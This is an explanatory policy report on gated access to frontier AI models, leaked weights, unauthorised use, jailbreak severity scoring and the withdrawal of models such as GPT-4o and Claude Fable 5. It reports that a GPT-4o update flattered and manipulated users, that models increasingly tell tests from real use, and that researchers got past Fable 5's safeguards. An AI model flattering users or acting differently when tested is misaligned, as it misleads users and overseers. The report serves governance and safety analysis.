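Defense Access thus adds little to what a user can do in an attack, so Anthropic risks less by admitting individuals to it. At the Red Team tier, the model failed only when it lacked the ability to do the task. Approving someone for that tier by mistake would give them access to nearly everything the model can do, though Anthropic still blocks some actions, such as deploying ransomware.

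OpenAI's figures show a similar jump. TechRadar's *OpenAI extends 'Daybreak' security project and reveals new cyber model* reports how often its models complied with a set of requests from defenders who analyse code or look for vulnerabilities. The general model GPT-5.6 Sol complied with 1.5 per cent for ordinary users and 2.0 per cent for Blue members, so passing the identity check for Blue membership made almost no difference on these tasks. GPT-5.6-Cyber, a specialised model for Red members, complied with 95 per cent.

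The newest models are even harder to get. OpenAI says an organisation with Red approval needs further approval for GPT-6 Cyber. An individual Blue member can use GPT-6 Astra, the model that met OpenAI's Critical threshold, but with the same safeguards as everybody else. Even approved users have to turn Daybreak on before making a request, because OpenAI leaves it off by default.

A developer can also let people use a model through a product without letting them prompt it directly. In August 2026 Anthropic began to offer Mythos 5 inside Claude Security, which scans a customer's code and suggests repairs. Anthropic's *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* says that any customer on its Enterprise plan could run these scans. Because the product restricts what the model does, the company can be less strict about who uses it. The makers of Wren, the invented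 voice model, could similarly offer a service that only restores the voices of patients who have recorded their consent.

An approved user on Hugging Face receives the model's weights. IBBIS also provides files, but it sorts them into tiers by hazard, so a scientist who needs only a summary of the results does not also get the software that produced the altered proteins.

### What researchers need

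Most of these programmes serve people who want to use a model. For *Structured Access for Third-Party Research on Frontier AI Models*, Bucknall and Trager (2023) reviewed published safety research and interviewed AI researchers. They found that researchers who study models often need more access, and they sorted access into five kinds, including fine-tuning.

*Sampling* means sending the model prompts and reading its answers. It can include seeing the probability the model gave to each possible next word, or changing how it chooses among them. *Inspecting* means looking at the model's internal numbers, such as its weights and its activations (the values it computes while processing a prompt), and *modifying* means changing them. The last kind of access is information about the model: its training data, its design, earlier snapshots from its training, or sister models of other sizes.

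How much access a researcher needs depends on the research question. Researchers can often measure whether a model will help with a crime by sending it prompts, preferably after some fine-tuning. Interpretability research, which tries to explain how a model arrives at its answers, often requires inspecting and modifying the model's internals. For example, a researcher might suppress one group of activations to see whether a dangerous behaviour disappears. Bucknall and Trager found that researchers choose their projects partly by what access they can get and have dropped some projects for lack of it. Others finished their experiments but could not explain the results because they did not know how the developer had built or trained the model.

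Bucknall and Trager recommended that developers build a "research API" for people they trust enough. It would show the probabilities behind each answer, allow fine-tuning, provide families of related models, disclose more about each model, and keep old versions running so that others could repeat experiments. They also asked for strong security because the API would expose commercially sensitive details.

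The cyber programmes meet few of these requests. They remove refusals, which helps people who test software, but users still work mainly by sampling the model's outputs. Old versions are also withdrawn. OpenAI will remove GPT-5.5-Cyber from its API on 1 February 2027, after which nobody outside the company can repeat experiments that depended on using it there. A gated download from Hugging Face has the weakest checks but gives researchers the fullest access, and the file keeps working for as long as somebody stores it. Bucknall and Trager's proposal would give researchers more access to a model's internals without giving them a copy, but the developer would have to build and protect a service that may never earn money.

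### Logging, revocation and appeals

Nobody can verify in advance what people will use a hosted model for, so its operator checks their use afterwards. Anthropic requires members of its programme to let it retain their data so that it can look for misuse. Automatic systems flag suspicious activity, and people review it. Amazon's cloud service Bedrock does not yet support this human review, so Anthropic does not generally offer the programme there.

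These records are sensitive because a defender's prompts may describe unrepaired flaws, which a thief who stole the log could attack. Anthropic plans to let eligible organisations keep the data in cloud storage that they control. In the meantime, organisations it had already exempted from data retention for Fable or Mythos can use the programme without having their data retained. The company gives up its usual record for these users of its strongest models, presumably because it trusts them or because they would not otherwise take part.

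OpenAI ties access to a named organisation and project. For GPT-6 Cyber, it also accepts requests only from approved internet addresses, so a stolen password alone would not let someone use the model from an unapproved one.

A company that hosts a model can easily revoke access to it. Anthropic reserves the right to review, narrow or withdraw a grant. OpenAI can suspend a customer at its sole discretion and without a refund. An individual who removes the security key from their account or lets their paid plan lapse can also lose access, and restoring the setting does not restore the approval. On Hugging Face, a publisher can revoke a user's permission, but this only prevents further downloads. IBBIS can stop sending files and enforce its agreement, but it cannot delete files a laboratory already has.

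Appeals are the least developed part of these gates. Anthropic's safeguards team reviews appeals submitted through a form by people whose accounts the company has banned. Its guidance for organisations that fail to get into the cyber programme lists likely reasons but no route of appeal. OpenAI's support staff cannot overturn a failed verification or explain the checks behind it. One user reported in *Possible bug in ChatGPT Cyber verification*, on OpenAI's forum, that the email removing their access recommended contacting support about any error, but support replied that the decision was outside its control. None of these companies offers an independent appeal, although a refusal can end a research project.

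### Leaked weights

Meta announced LLaMA, a family of language models with between 7 billion and 65 billion weights, on 24 February 2023. It published the inference code publicly but sent the weights only to people it approved. Academics, government bodies, civil-society groups and industrial research laboratories could apply through a form, and Meta decided case by case. The licence prohibited commercial use. Meta wanted researchers who lacked a large laboratory's computers to be able to study problems such as bias and false statements in language models.

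On 3 March somebody posted a BitTorrent link to the weights on the message board 4chan. BitTorrent users pass pieces of a file directly to one another, so Meta could not end the sharing by closing one website. Another person proposed adding the link to Meta's own GitHub page for LLaMA, ostensibly to save the company bandwidth. Meta acknowledged that some people had tried to get round its approval process, but said it would continue to share the model with researchers. It also sent takedown notices to websites that offered copies.

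Within days of the leak, the programmer Georgi Gerganov published llama.cpp, a program that could run the smaller LLaMA models on an ordinary laptop. With it and the leaked file, any competent hobbyist could run a model intended for approved researchers. In June the US senators Richard Blumenthal and Josh Hawley wrote to Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, asking how the company had assessed the risks before distributing the weights. The following month Meta released Llama 2. Anyone who accepted its terms could obtain it, and most companies could use it commercially.

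A better identity check would probably not have prevented the leak. Even if Meta judged every applicant correctly, it still relied on each of them, and on everyone with access to their computers, to keep the weights secret. Giving each recipient a slightly different copy might have discouraged some people from sharing it and helped to trace the leak, but it would not have allowed Meta to withdraw the leaked weights.

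The licence still had some effect. Law-abiding companies could not safely build products on LLaMA, and in April 2023 a project called RedPajama began to reproduce the model's training data so that they could have an equivalent. A gated download can therefore restrain people who have something to lose from breaking a contract, but that group does not usually include fraudsters.

The Stable Diffusion leak is weaker evidence against gated access than the LLaMA leak, which defeated the whole purpose of the approval process. Stability AI gave the Stable Diffusion weights to researchers on 10 August 2022 and released them to the public on 22 August. Somebody leaked them on 4chan before the public release, which took away the company's choice of date. Solaiman gives 12 days for the leak, but that is the gap between the two releases.

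### Unapproved users

A hosted model avoids this problem as long as the weights stay on the host's computers, but people can still use it without permission. A small group from a private channel on the chat service Discord reportedly began using Mythos Preview on 7 April 2026, the day Anthropic announced it. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026), in *A group of users leaked Anthropic’s AI model Mythos by reportedly guessing*, retells the account the group gave Bloomberg. One member worked for an Anthropic contractor and already had some access. The group guessed where on the network Anthropic kept the model, using information about the company's habits that hackers had taken from Mercor, a start-up that supplies AI training data.

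The Next Web reports that the group showed screenshots and a live demonstration to Bloomberg. Anthropic said it was investigating a report of unauthorised access through a supplier's systems and had no evidence of any effect beyond those systems. The group had reportedly not used the model for attacks. Tech Brew (2026) noted in its headline that the group got access to Mythos before CISA, the US government's cybersecurity agency.

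David Lindner, the head of information security at the software company Contrast Security, told Quiroz-Gutierrez that such a leak was bound to happen. Anthropic had given some 40 companies access to the model, but Lindner estimated that thousands of people within them could probably use it. If each of *n* people independently has a probability *p* of letting an outsider in, the chance that at least one does is 1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ. If *p* is one in a thousand, a figure invented for illustration, the chance is about 4 per cent with 40 people and about 95 per cent with 3,000. The risk therefore depends more on the number of people with access than on the number of organisations. Lindner also concluded that China must have the model. The Discord case makes that more plausible, but it is not evidence that it happened.

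Supporters of gates can fairly describe this as a failure at one supplier. The group could use the model but did not get the weights, so Anthropic could cut off its access and examine what it had done, which Meta could not do with LLaMA. The timing is harder to defend, because the group said it still had access when Bloomberg published its report on 21 April, two weeks after the announcement. Monitoring can limit the damage only if somebody notices the intruder, and here the first warning seems to have come from Bloomberg.

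Anthropic's later rules address several of these weaknesses. Members of the Defense tier have until 15 December 2026 to adopt phishing-resistant sign-in methods and stop using API keys, the long passwords that software uses to identify itself. Until then, each key expires after seven days. Gated access is easier to defend as a way to reduce misuse than as a guarantee against it. OpenAI states in *Request Daybreak Access* that it expects its checks to reduce the risk in combination with its other safeguards, not to prevent all misuse.

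Gated access can also do a great deal of good even if a few people get through who shouldn't. Glasswing's partners found at least 129,000 verified vulnerabilities in their systems between April and July 2026, according to Anthropic figures reported by Help Net Security. The gate would have been a mistake only if the harm done by people who wrongly gained access outweighed the benefit of the repairs. But flaws must be checked and repaired after they are found, and Anthropic said in June that this work had become the bottleneck.

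### Researchers shut out

Gated access can also fail by keeping out people who should be admitted. In June 2026 researchers learned that Anthropic, without telling them, had been limiting some of their work with Claude Fable 5, a new publicly available model. The restriction affected people who used the model to develop competing AI models. Dent (2026) reported on 11 June, in *Anthropic backtracks on policy that 'sabotaged' researchers' work*, that the company was reversing the policy. The dispute was separate from the US government's order to suspend access to Fable 5.

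A hidden restriction harms research more than an open refusal, because a researcher who doesn't know that an answer was deliberately weakened may record it as the best the model can do and publish a false result. After an open refusal, the researcher knows that the experiment has failed and can look for another model. Bucknall and Trager had already found that researchers struggled to interpret experiments because they knew too little about the models, and the developer's hidden restriction added to what they didn't know.

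There is a case for hiding blocks from attackers, who can use visible ones to work out which prompt to change and, after repeated attempts, to map the safeguard. But people who build rival models are not hostile in that sense. Their work may threaten Anthropic's business or speed up a technology that the company considers dangerous, but neither is a reason to mislead them about a tool they are paying for. A company could state openly that it limits such work without revealing exactly how it detects it.

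Around 19 August 2026, users whom OpenAI had already approved reported on the forum thread *Trusted Access for Cyber disappeared from my account* that their Daybreak Blue access had vanished without warning. One had used it for more than a month and another for a single day. OpenAI said a technical issue had affected a limited number of users and asked them to verify their identity again. Several then failed the new check. One tried three times and was then blocked from starting again.

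OpenAI has since apologised and called the disruption its own error. It said it had corrected a fault in its verification process and removed access from the affected accounts. The fault may have let in people who should not have qualified, in which case some of the later refusals were correct. The new check may also have been faulty, as some users believed. Neither users nor outsiders can tell, because OpenAI does not explain individual results. The thread attracted people with complaints, so it cannot be used to estimate how often the system works.

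Both companies deliberately exclude independent researchers from the upper tier, however good their record, because organisations are easier to check and to hold to a contract. This is a reasonable way to reduce risk, but it favours people with an employer and pushes others towards open-weight models, which they can use without permission or monitoring. In June, Anthropic estimated that hundreds of thousands of organisations, researchers and maintainers would probably need the most advanced cyber tools. Glasswing then had about 200 members, and the company said that nobody had yet built safeguards good enough for a general release.

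### Examiners chosen by the developer

The developer also decides who may look for faults in its model, though the examiners it chooses can still find them. Anthropic let two government institutes, the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation and the UK AI Security Institute, test several versions of the filters that protect its models from jailbreaks. Anthropic reports that the institutes found a range of vulnerabilities before and after deployment, and that it used the findings to improve the filters. The company had a strong interest in hearing about these faults because a jailbreak could embarrass it.

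A company has less interest in supporting outside research when a finding would delay a launch or support a lawsuit. A researcher who depends on the company for access may then hesitate to publish, even if nobody threatens them. *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming*, a 2024 paper by Shayne Longpre, Sayash Kapoor and colleagues, makes this argument. They considered the companies' own researcher programmes a poor substitute for independent access, because the programmes represented too few people, had too little funding and were not independent of the company's interests. They asked developers to promise not to sue researchers or suspend their accounts if they test a model in good faith and follow rules for reporting what they find. Such a promise protects researchers who already have access but doesn't open a gated model to anyone new.

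*A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* proposes taking decisions about access away from developers. Independent bodies, such as national AI safety institutes, would define tiers of access and the evidence each requires, and auditors would have a right to access the more capable models. The paper concedes that developers can decide faster. Developers also know their models best, and they face the consequences if an examiner loses control of a login.

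Anthropic reviews applicants for Specialized Access together with the US government, so the company does not decide alone. But the government is likely to judge applicants by national security, which may not help a foreign scientist or a critic of its policies. The IBBIS arrangement separates the roles more fully, since the scientists who produced the dangerous material do not choose who may check it. IBBIS can control access because the material consists of files that it can store and send. An independent body that controlled access to Mythos would still need Anthropic to run the model, and Anthropic could switch it off.

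## Deciding that a release has become unacceptable

A model that passed every review can still prove too dangerous to leave available. O'Brien, Ee and Williams (2023), in *Deployment Corrections*, give two reasons. Testers miss some dangers because they cannot reproduce everything that people and other software will do with a model. A released model can also become more capable, for example when somebody connects it to new tools. In one of their invented cases, a company raises the number of requests a customer may send each hour, without changing the model itself. Agents built on the model, which used to stall after a few minutes, can then keep running, and a political group uses them to destabilise a small country.

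Firms have no standard procedure for responding when they discover that a release has become unacceptable. *AI Security Priorities* (2026), a research agenda, describes current responses to AI incidents as fragmented and sometimes improvised. The grounds that firms, governments and researchers have given for acting include use outside the model's stated purpose, a missing check, harm to identifiable people, a capability that existing tools don't have, the lack of a fix, and a breach of the law.

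### Purpose and procedure

Microsoft said it withdrew the code of VibeVoice, its speech model, because people had used it outside its stated purpose. O'Brien and colleagues note that the US standards institute NIST also advises organisations to prepare to deactivate AI systems whose results do not fit their intended use. To apply this test, a firm needs a written purpose for the model and some record of how people use it. For a hosted model, the logs provide that record. For downloaded weights, Tse and colleagues suggest indirect signs, such as abuse of similar hosted models and altered copies posted publicly. These signs can reveal a kind of misuse but not how common it is.

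The test catches harmless users along with criminals. If Wren, the invented voice model, has research as its stated purpose, a teacher who records a lesson with it fails the test, as does a fraudster. Misuse can also be hard to tell from intended use. Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues (2024) point out in *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* that somebody who searches software for flaws may be defending it or preparing to attack it. Use outside the stated purpose is a good reason to investigate, but the firm still has to find out whether that use hurt anyone.

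A missing check is easier to prove, because the evidence is in the firm's own files. Microsoft, for example, found that nobody had run the toxicity test on WizardLM-2. But a missing check shows only that the firm doesn't know how dangerous the model is. This gives the firm a reason to restrict access until somebody runs the test, which may show that the model was harmless.

A complete file can also be misleading. Tse and colleagues recommend that developers test again after any material change in a model's training data, training methods, design, tools or availability. Results from before such a change describe a different system. They also warn that models increasingly distinguish tests from real use, so even a recent pass may be too favourable.

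### Harm to identifiable people

Harm to particular people is the most direct evidence that a release has become unacceptable, because it does not depend on a forecast. The firm needs to know who was harmed, how, and whether its model was involved. Kapoor and colleagues discuss sexual images made of real people without their consent. Users have fine-tuned open image models to depict a specific person, and once somebody shares the altered model, others can use it with little skill. The researchers found several incidents in which this use of open models had clearly harmed someone.

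Harm is often hard to trace to a particular model. A faked voice on the telephone doesn't reveal which program produced it, and people who run open-weight models can remove any built-in label. A firm may therefore withdraw the wrong model, or leave the responsible one available because nobody can prove the connection. Many victims also never report what happened, and some never learn of it.

A firm that waits for a named victim will also act too late on some dangers. A model's help with a biological weapon may cause no harm until a great many people are hurt at once. Large numbers of false news stories can do damage even if no individual can show an injury.

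Even a well-documented case may not show that the release made things worse. Kapoor and colleagues mention a bot on the messaging service Telegram that used older techniques to produce more than 100,000 sexualised images of women. A fraud committed with Wren might likewise have happened with another voice program. To find out, the firm has to compare Wren with what was already available.

### What the model adds

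Kapoor and colleagues built their method for assessing open-weight models around marginal risk, the added harm that OpenAI later tried to estimate for gpt-oss. An assessment has six steps:

1. Identify the threat, including who would misuse the model, how, and with what resources.
2. Describe the risk that exists without open models.
3. Describe the defences that already exist.
4. Look for evidence of what open models add to the risk, given those defences.
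5. Consider how easily people could defend against the addition.
6. State the uncertainties and assumptions.

The researchers checked seven earlier studies of misuse, each on a different danger, and found that six left at least one step incomplete. On their own, those six did not show that open models had increased the danger, though they were not necessarily wrong.

Kapoor and colleagues then assessed two examples and reached opposite conclusions. They judged the marginal risk low for automated searches for software flaws. Attackers had long had tools for this, some free, and the researchers knew of no evidence that criminals had succeeded with open models. Defenders could use the same models and had better access to their own systems. The researchers judged the marginal risk considerable for sexual images of real people. The models could run on a phone or laptop, users could easily get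 round the safeguards, and people would go on misusing the versions already released. The researchers thought it more practical to act against models specially tuned for such images, and against the images themselves, than to stop the spread of general image models.

The low rating for software flaws, from February 2024, depended on a stated assumption that better models would not dramatically change the balance between attackers and defenders. Two years later, Anthropic restricted Claude Mythos Preview because it feared such a change. This shows why a firm should keep a record of the assumptions behind its original assessment and check from time to time whether they still hold. Mythos is a hosted model, however, so the case does not prove that open models have become dangerous in the same way.

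Kapoor and colleagues say that their method is not a complete guide to release decisions. It does not weigh risks against benefits, account for the downsides of withholding a model, or cover dangers nobody has thought of. The evidence is also still limited. Casper and colleagues wrote in 2026 that it was unclear how much risk open-weight models add compared with closed ones.

It is also harder to judge what a model adds to existing tools once it has been public for a while. If thousands of people have downloaded Wren, the existing tools include those copies, so leaving the files up adds almost nothing. By this reasoning, a firm could release anything and then cite its own release as the reason not to withdraw it. The firm can avoid this problem by making two comparisons. It can compare Wren with other voice programs to see whether the release made fraud easier, and compare a world with the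 official download to one with only the existing copies to see whether withdrawal would help.

### Small additions that sum to a large one

Critics of marginal risk object that releases can each look acceptable but together do great damage. The *International AI Safety Report* (2025) compares this to the story of a frog that stays in slowly heating water until it is boiled. Suppose, with invented figures, that every new model raises the risk of some crime by 5 per cent over the last, and that firms accept any increase below 10 per cent. Every model passes, but after 15 releases the risk has more than doubled. If firms instead measured the total increase from a fixed starting point and set the limit at 50 per cent, the ninth release would fail.

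In *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence*, Raman, Madkour and colleagues (2025) think the danger is greatest with open weights, because releases that nobody can switch off accumulate. They call justifying each open release by comparing it with the last one a slippery slope. They recommend fixed limits with a margin of safety. For open-weight models that could help with weapons, for example, the limit might be halfway to the ability of a human expert. But they warn against treating every measurable increase as intolerable, because this would discourage developers from measuring carefully.

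The objection is stronger against publishing a new model than against leaving an old one up. A firm that declines to publish avoids adding to the total risk. If ten similar models are already available and one firm withdraws its own, its users lose something but the total risk hardly changes. A fixed limit would work better if a regulator applied it to all ten models, or if the firms agreed to act together. Marginal risk is still the better guide to what one firm can achieve alone, provided that the small effect of withdrawing a model isn't taken as evidence that the danger is small.

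### Repairs and laws

A serious fault may justify only a short interruption if the firm can repair it. To show that it can, the firm needs a repair that testers have tried to defeat, or at least a credible date for one. Resilient Cyber's *Do We Need a CVSS for AI Jailbreaks?* recounts that the NIST scientist Apostol Vassilev published a proof in June 2026 that no finite set of safeguards can withstand every hostile prompt. A firm that insisted on a perfect repair would therefore have to withdraw every language model. It has to judge whether a partial repair reduces the danger enough, and whether users can tolerate a stricter filter.

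For open weights the test says very little, because every faulty release lacks a complete repair, whether the fault is trivial or grave.

The firm may also have less time than it expects. According to CNAS (2026), a Washington think tank, the US government restricted Claude Fable 5 after Anthropic did not immediately fix a reported jailbreak and disable access.

A government order is the easiest ground to establish, and a firm must comply even if it disagrees. Without an order or a court ruling, the firm must rely on its lawyers' opinion, which other lawyers may dispute. Legality is also an unreliable guide to danger. The government's order applied to Fable 5 and Mythos 5, although Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that several weaker models could find the same software flaws. And a harmful release can be lawful because legislators have not yet dealt with the harm.

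A developer has not necessarily broken the law when someone uses its model to commit a crime. Proposed laws on faked sexual images, for instance, would penalise the people who make and share such images. Tse and colleagues consider it unsettled who is responsible when somebody modifies an open-weight model for a harmful purpose.

### Anthropic's severity scale

A firm that receives many reports of faults also needs to decide which are worst. In July 2026 Anthropic published an early draft of the Cyber Jailbreak Severity (CJS) scale, a method for scoring jailbreaks that unlock help with cyberattacks. It was developing the scale with partners in Project Glasswing. The scorer rates each jailbreak on four axes.

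| Axis | What it measures | Low score | High score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capability gain | How far the jailbreak takes an attacker beyond existing tools | Zero if it adds nothing | 4 if the output is as good as an expert's, or greatly speeds up experts, with severe consequences |
| Breadth | How many targets, tasks or types of attack it works on | Zero if it works on only one vulnerability | It works on many |
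| Ease of weaponization | How little effort it takes to turn the known technique into an attack | It takes skill and many attempts | It works on the first or second try |
| Discoverability | How easily an attacker can obtain the technique | Zero if it takes months of specialist work or a trusted reporter keeps it secret | Full marks if it is already public |

The capability gain axis concerns expertise in computer security, while the ease of weaponization axis concerns expertise in using language models. Capability gain also depends on the quality of the output. If a jailbroken model produces a hundred supposed flaws and only an expert can pick out the three real ones, capability gain is lower because the attacker still has to supply the expertise.

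The scorer starts with capability gain. If it is zero, the scoring ends and the jailbreak is CJS-0 ("none" or "informational"). Otherwise the scorer adds up the four scores and converts the total into CJS-1 (low), CJS-2 (medium), CJS-3 (high) or CJS-4 (critical). Each level is meant to be several times more serious than the one below, so a CJS-4 jailbreak is meant to be much more than twice as serious as a CJS-2.

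Judgement may then raise the level but may not lower it. Anthropic gives three examples of reasons to raise it:

- the jailbreak has produced something dangerous in itself, such as an unknown critical flaw in widely used software;
- the developer has no repair in the near term;
- an attacker could combine the jailbreak with other unrepaired faults to do much more harm.

Adding scores can understate the danger of a narrow, difficult and secret technique, which scores low on three axes even if the one thing it unlocks is disastrous. The first reason corrects for this. The ban on lowering a level is useful because the scorer may work for the company whose model is at fault. It does not remove that conflict of interest, since a lenient scorer can still give low scores on the axes.

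Anthropic illustrates the scale with Log4Shell, a flaw in a component that many programs use to record their activity. In two of its three examples, a jailbroken model finds the flaw in December 2021. Anthropic assumes that no other tool or model could have found it then, so the jailbreak gives an attacker something new and counts as more severe. In the third example, a present-day model finds the same flaw, which is now famous and detected by every scanner, so capability gain is zero and the jailbreak is CJS-0.

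A level is therefore valid only for the date it was assigned. Capability gain tends to fall as other tools catch up. Casper and colleagues cite research that puts open-weight models only six to twelve months behind the best closed ones, so a fault that is serious in January may score much lower by December. Discoverability tends to rise, because a secret technique may become public at any time. If a firm scores a jailbreak only once, that score could later be too high or too low.

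The scale shares the main weakness of marginal risk. Suppose ten companies' models all learn to find a dangerous class of flaws in the same year. A jailbreak of any one of them might score zero because the other nine can do as much, even though attackers are far better equipped than they were the year before. The zero rule is a sensible way to decide which jailbreak to repair first, but it cannot show whether the models as a group have become too dangerous.

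The draft covers only cybersecurity, but its axes could be adapted to a model like Wren. Capability gain would measure how much more convincing it is than other voice programs, and breadth how many languages and voices it can imitate. The remaining axes, discoverability and ease of weaponization, would add little information because Wren is free to download and works from a ten-second recording, so both would be high from the first day. The result would depend mostly on capability gain, which the firm would need to measure with listening tests against rival programs.

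Resilient Cyber, a computer security newsletter, calls the four axes a reasonable start but objects that they leave out where a model is used. The same jailbreak is far more dangerous in a model that can operate a company's live systems than in one that answers customers' questions. The newsletter's author also doubts that companies should maintain the scale used to judge their own models, and would prefer that an independent organisation do so, such as OWASP, a software security non-profit. The author acknowledges having helped to found OWASP's AI scoring project.

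### Graded responses

A firm that decides something is wrong has options between doing nothing and switching the model off. O'Brien and colleagues describe five groups of "deployment corrections", which a developer can combine.

| Response | Examples |
|---|---|
| Restrict users | Block particular people or groups, or admit only those on an approved list |
| Restrict frequency | Limit the number of prompts, users or applications |
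| Restrict abilities | Filter outputs, stop users from fine-tuning the model, or reduce how much text it can take into account |
| Restrict uses | Prohibit high-stakes applications, cut off outside tools, or offer only specialised versions |
| Shut down | Take the model off the market, cut its power, destroy it, or keep it offline until an independent review approves its return |

The milder responses let a firm act before it is sure how serious the problem is. In the case of the agents that destabilised a small country, the company brings back the hourly limit for nearly everybody except customers such as emergency services. It identifies the people responsible, adds further restrictions and lifts the limit several months later.

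Shutting down a model becomes harder as more people come to depend on it. O'Brien and colleagues cite two early shutdowns. Microsoft shut down its chatbot Tay after 16 hours because it sent offensive messages, and Meta took down Galactica, a language model for science, after three days because it made things up. Hardly anybody had built anything on either. If a hospital or power company relies on a model, a sudden shutdown may itself endanger people. The researchers therefore want developers and these customers to agree in advance on a fallback, such as an older model, ordinary software or human staff.

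In another of their invented cases, attackers get past a company's filters faster than its staff can repair them, and the model begins to give out dangerous biological information. The company considers keeping the service open for approved customers, but attackers could probably break into those customers' accounts, so it removes the model for everyone. The company had to act quickly because the harm was severe, but it chose a full shutdown because no smaller restriction would have worked.

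The scheme assumes a hosted model, as O'Brien and colleagues acknowledge. Tse and colleagues sort open-weight releases into green, yellow and red zones, where red means an unacceptable risk. If a model moves into the red zone after release, they can recommend only that the wider ecosystem respond. For example, the sites that distribute models could check who downloads them and watch for misuse.

Later work has extended the scheme without replacing it. *Adapting cybersecurity frameworks to manage frontier AI risks* (2024) repeats the range of responses and stresses that a developer needs continuous monitoring and preset thresholds to use them. *AI Loss of Control Incident Management* (2026) treats the resilience of the surroundings, as well as the developer's actions, as part of the response to a loss of control. *AI Security Priorities* calls for developers, the organisations that use their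 models, and regulators to have standard playbooks that are tested in exercises.

### Thresholds for withdrawal

O'Brien and colleagues advise developers to decide before an incident what would trigger a response. In their biological weapons example, the trigger is clear evidence that someone has used the model to design a dangerous new pathogen, or has used the same abilities to design a harmless organism. The company then calls an emergency meeting, keeps the model available only to customers whose safety depends on it, and moves everyone else to the previous version until it has dealt with the problem.

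Few firms appear to have specified what findings would lead them to withdraw a model. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, developers' safety frameworks also cover models already in use, but a firm can promise to monitor a model without specifying such findings. xAI, the developer of the chatbot Grok, comes closer. Its framework says that the company "may temporarily fully shut down" a system if it judges that leaving the system running would materially and unjustifiably increase the likelihood of a catastrophe. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) marked xAI down for words such as "may", which leave it free to do nothing. Tse and colleagues report that nobody has yet set specific risk thresholds for open-weight models.

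Companies have reasons to avoid a firm commitment to withdraw a model. A company that withdraws one can lose money, customers and reputation, and may face legal claims, while a less careful competitor keeps its model on sale. A better reason for flexibility is that the worst incident may be one nobody foresaw, and a company with a fixed list of triggers might wrongly conclude that it need not act. O'Brien and colleagues would therefore let staff respond even when no threshold has been crossed. They cite Toyota's factories, where any production-line worker can pull a cord to stop the line.

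A published threshold would still help if the firm had to act once it was crossed but could act sooner. Outsiders could then check whether the firm had kept its word, and a research group would know before release what might end the project. The makers of Wren could promise, for instance, to close the demo after a set number of confirmed frauds. The number would be somewhat arbitrary, but the firm would have chosen it before having a popular model to defend.

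### From severity to a remedy

After assigning a severity level, the firm must still choose a response. Anthropic plans to use its scale to calibrate its responses, but in the announcement of 30 June it promised a specific action only for the most severe class, such as a jailbreak that attackers are using to devastate power grids or banks. It would then begin "preliminary mitigations" as soon as it had confirmed the severity, a phrase that could cover anything from a stricter filter to a shutdown.

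Software security has had a similar problem. For nearly two decades, organisations have rated flaws from 0 to 10 with the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS), which Anthropic took as a model. Many used the score to decide what to repair first, although it does not show whether anyone is exploiting a flaw or whether attackers can reach the affected computer. On 10 June 2026 CISA (2026) ordered US federal agencies to repair high-risk flaws quickly and put off the rest. Securin's *ssvc just got teeth half the decision was never in the cve* explains that agencies must establish whether the affected system is publicly reachable, whether attackers are known to have exploited the flaw, whether an attack can be fully automated, and how much control it would give. If all four answers indicate the greatest danger, the agency has three days to repair the flaw. Otherwise it may have 14 days, 60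 days or until the next upgrade.

AI developers could borrow the method by considering whether people are already misusing a model, whether it can act on real systems, and how quickly the misuse could spread. But a developer has to choose the remedy as well as the deadline, while CISA's rule only has to set a deadline because the remedy for a software flaw is nearly always to install a patch. Even so, security specialists quoted in Infosecurity Magazine's *CISA Orders Agencies to Patch by Risk, Not Severity* expect agencies to find the rule hard to carry out.

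That choice depends on facts a severity level leaves out. If three customers are responsible for all the misuse of a hosted model, the developer can block them and keep serving everyone else. If the same misuse comes from thousands of accounts the developer cannot trace, it may have to suspend the model, unless a filter would stop the harm or a hospital relies on the model and has no fallback. If the weights are public, none of these measures will affect copies already downloaded, and the developer has to decide whether to remove the files it still controls.

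## Suspending a hosted model and restoring access

A firm that hosts a model can switch it off within hours and restore it later. It first has to confirm that the reported fault is real, then choose between a narrow fix, such as a new filter, and suspending the model entirely. It tells users what has changed, repairs the fault, tests the repair and restores access, sometimes to a few users before the rest. OpenAI took about two days to reverse an update to GPT-4o in April 2025. Anthropic took almost three weeks to bring back Claude Fable 5 in June 2026, partly because it disagreed with the US government about whether there was a serious fault.

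### The GPT-4o rollback

OpenAI began rolling out a new version of GPT-4o, the model then behind ChatGPT, on Thursday 24 April 2025 and finished the next day. The new version flattered users, endorsed their doubts, fed their anger and encouraged impulsive decisions. By Sunday, OpenAI had concluded from early reactions that the model was not behaving as intended.

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes a repair in two stages. Late on Sunday, staff changed the system prompt, the instructions a developer places before every conversation, which quickly reduced much of the harm. On Monday the company began restoring the previous version of the model. This took about 24 hours because a hasty switch could have caused new faults in the service.

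Suspending the model completely caused users little disruption because OpenAI could restore an earlier version that behaved better before looking for the cause of the problem. A developer whose first model goes wrong has no earlier version to restore.

OpenAI had found it harder to confirm the fault than to remove it. Before launch, the model did well in automated tests and in an A/B test, in which the company gives a new version to a small share of users and compares their reactions with everyone else's. Some expert testers thought that the model felt slightly off, but OpenAI had no specific test for flattery and relied on the good results. Part of the training had rewarded answers that users marked with a thumbs-up, and people often prefer an answer that agrees with them. The A/B test also relied on users' approval, so it was poorly suited to detecting a model that pleased them too much.

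OpenAI had expected few people to notice the update, so it did not announce it in advance. After the rollback it promised to explain even small updates, add a test for flattery, and block a launch over bad behaviour even if the only evidence was a tester's judgement. It shelved GPT-6.1 Astra in September 2026, which is consistent with that promise.

### The order against Fable 5 and Mythos 5

Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 are the same underlying model with different safeguards. Fable 5, the public version, had filters that passed requests about cybersecurity and biology to an older model, Claude Opus 4.8. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and was available only to members of Project Glasswing.

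| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| 9 June | Anthropic releases both models |
| 11 June | Amazon tells US officials that its researchers have got past Fable 5's safeguards |
| 12 June | The Commerce Department imposes export controls; Anthropic switches off both models |
| 26 June | The department lets approved organisations use Mythos 5 again |
| 30 June | The department lifts the controls on both models |
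| 1 July | Fable 5 returns worldwide |

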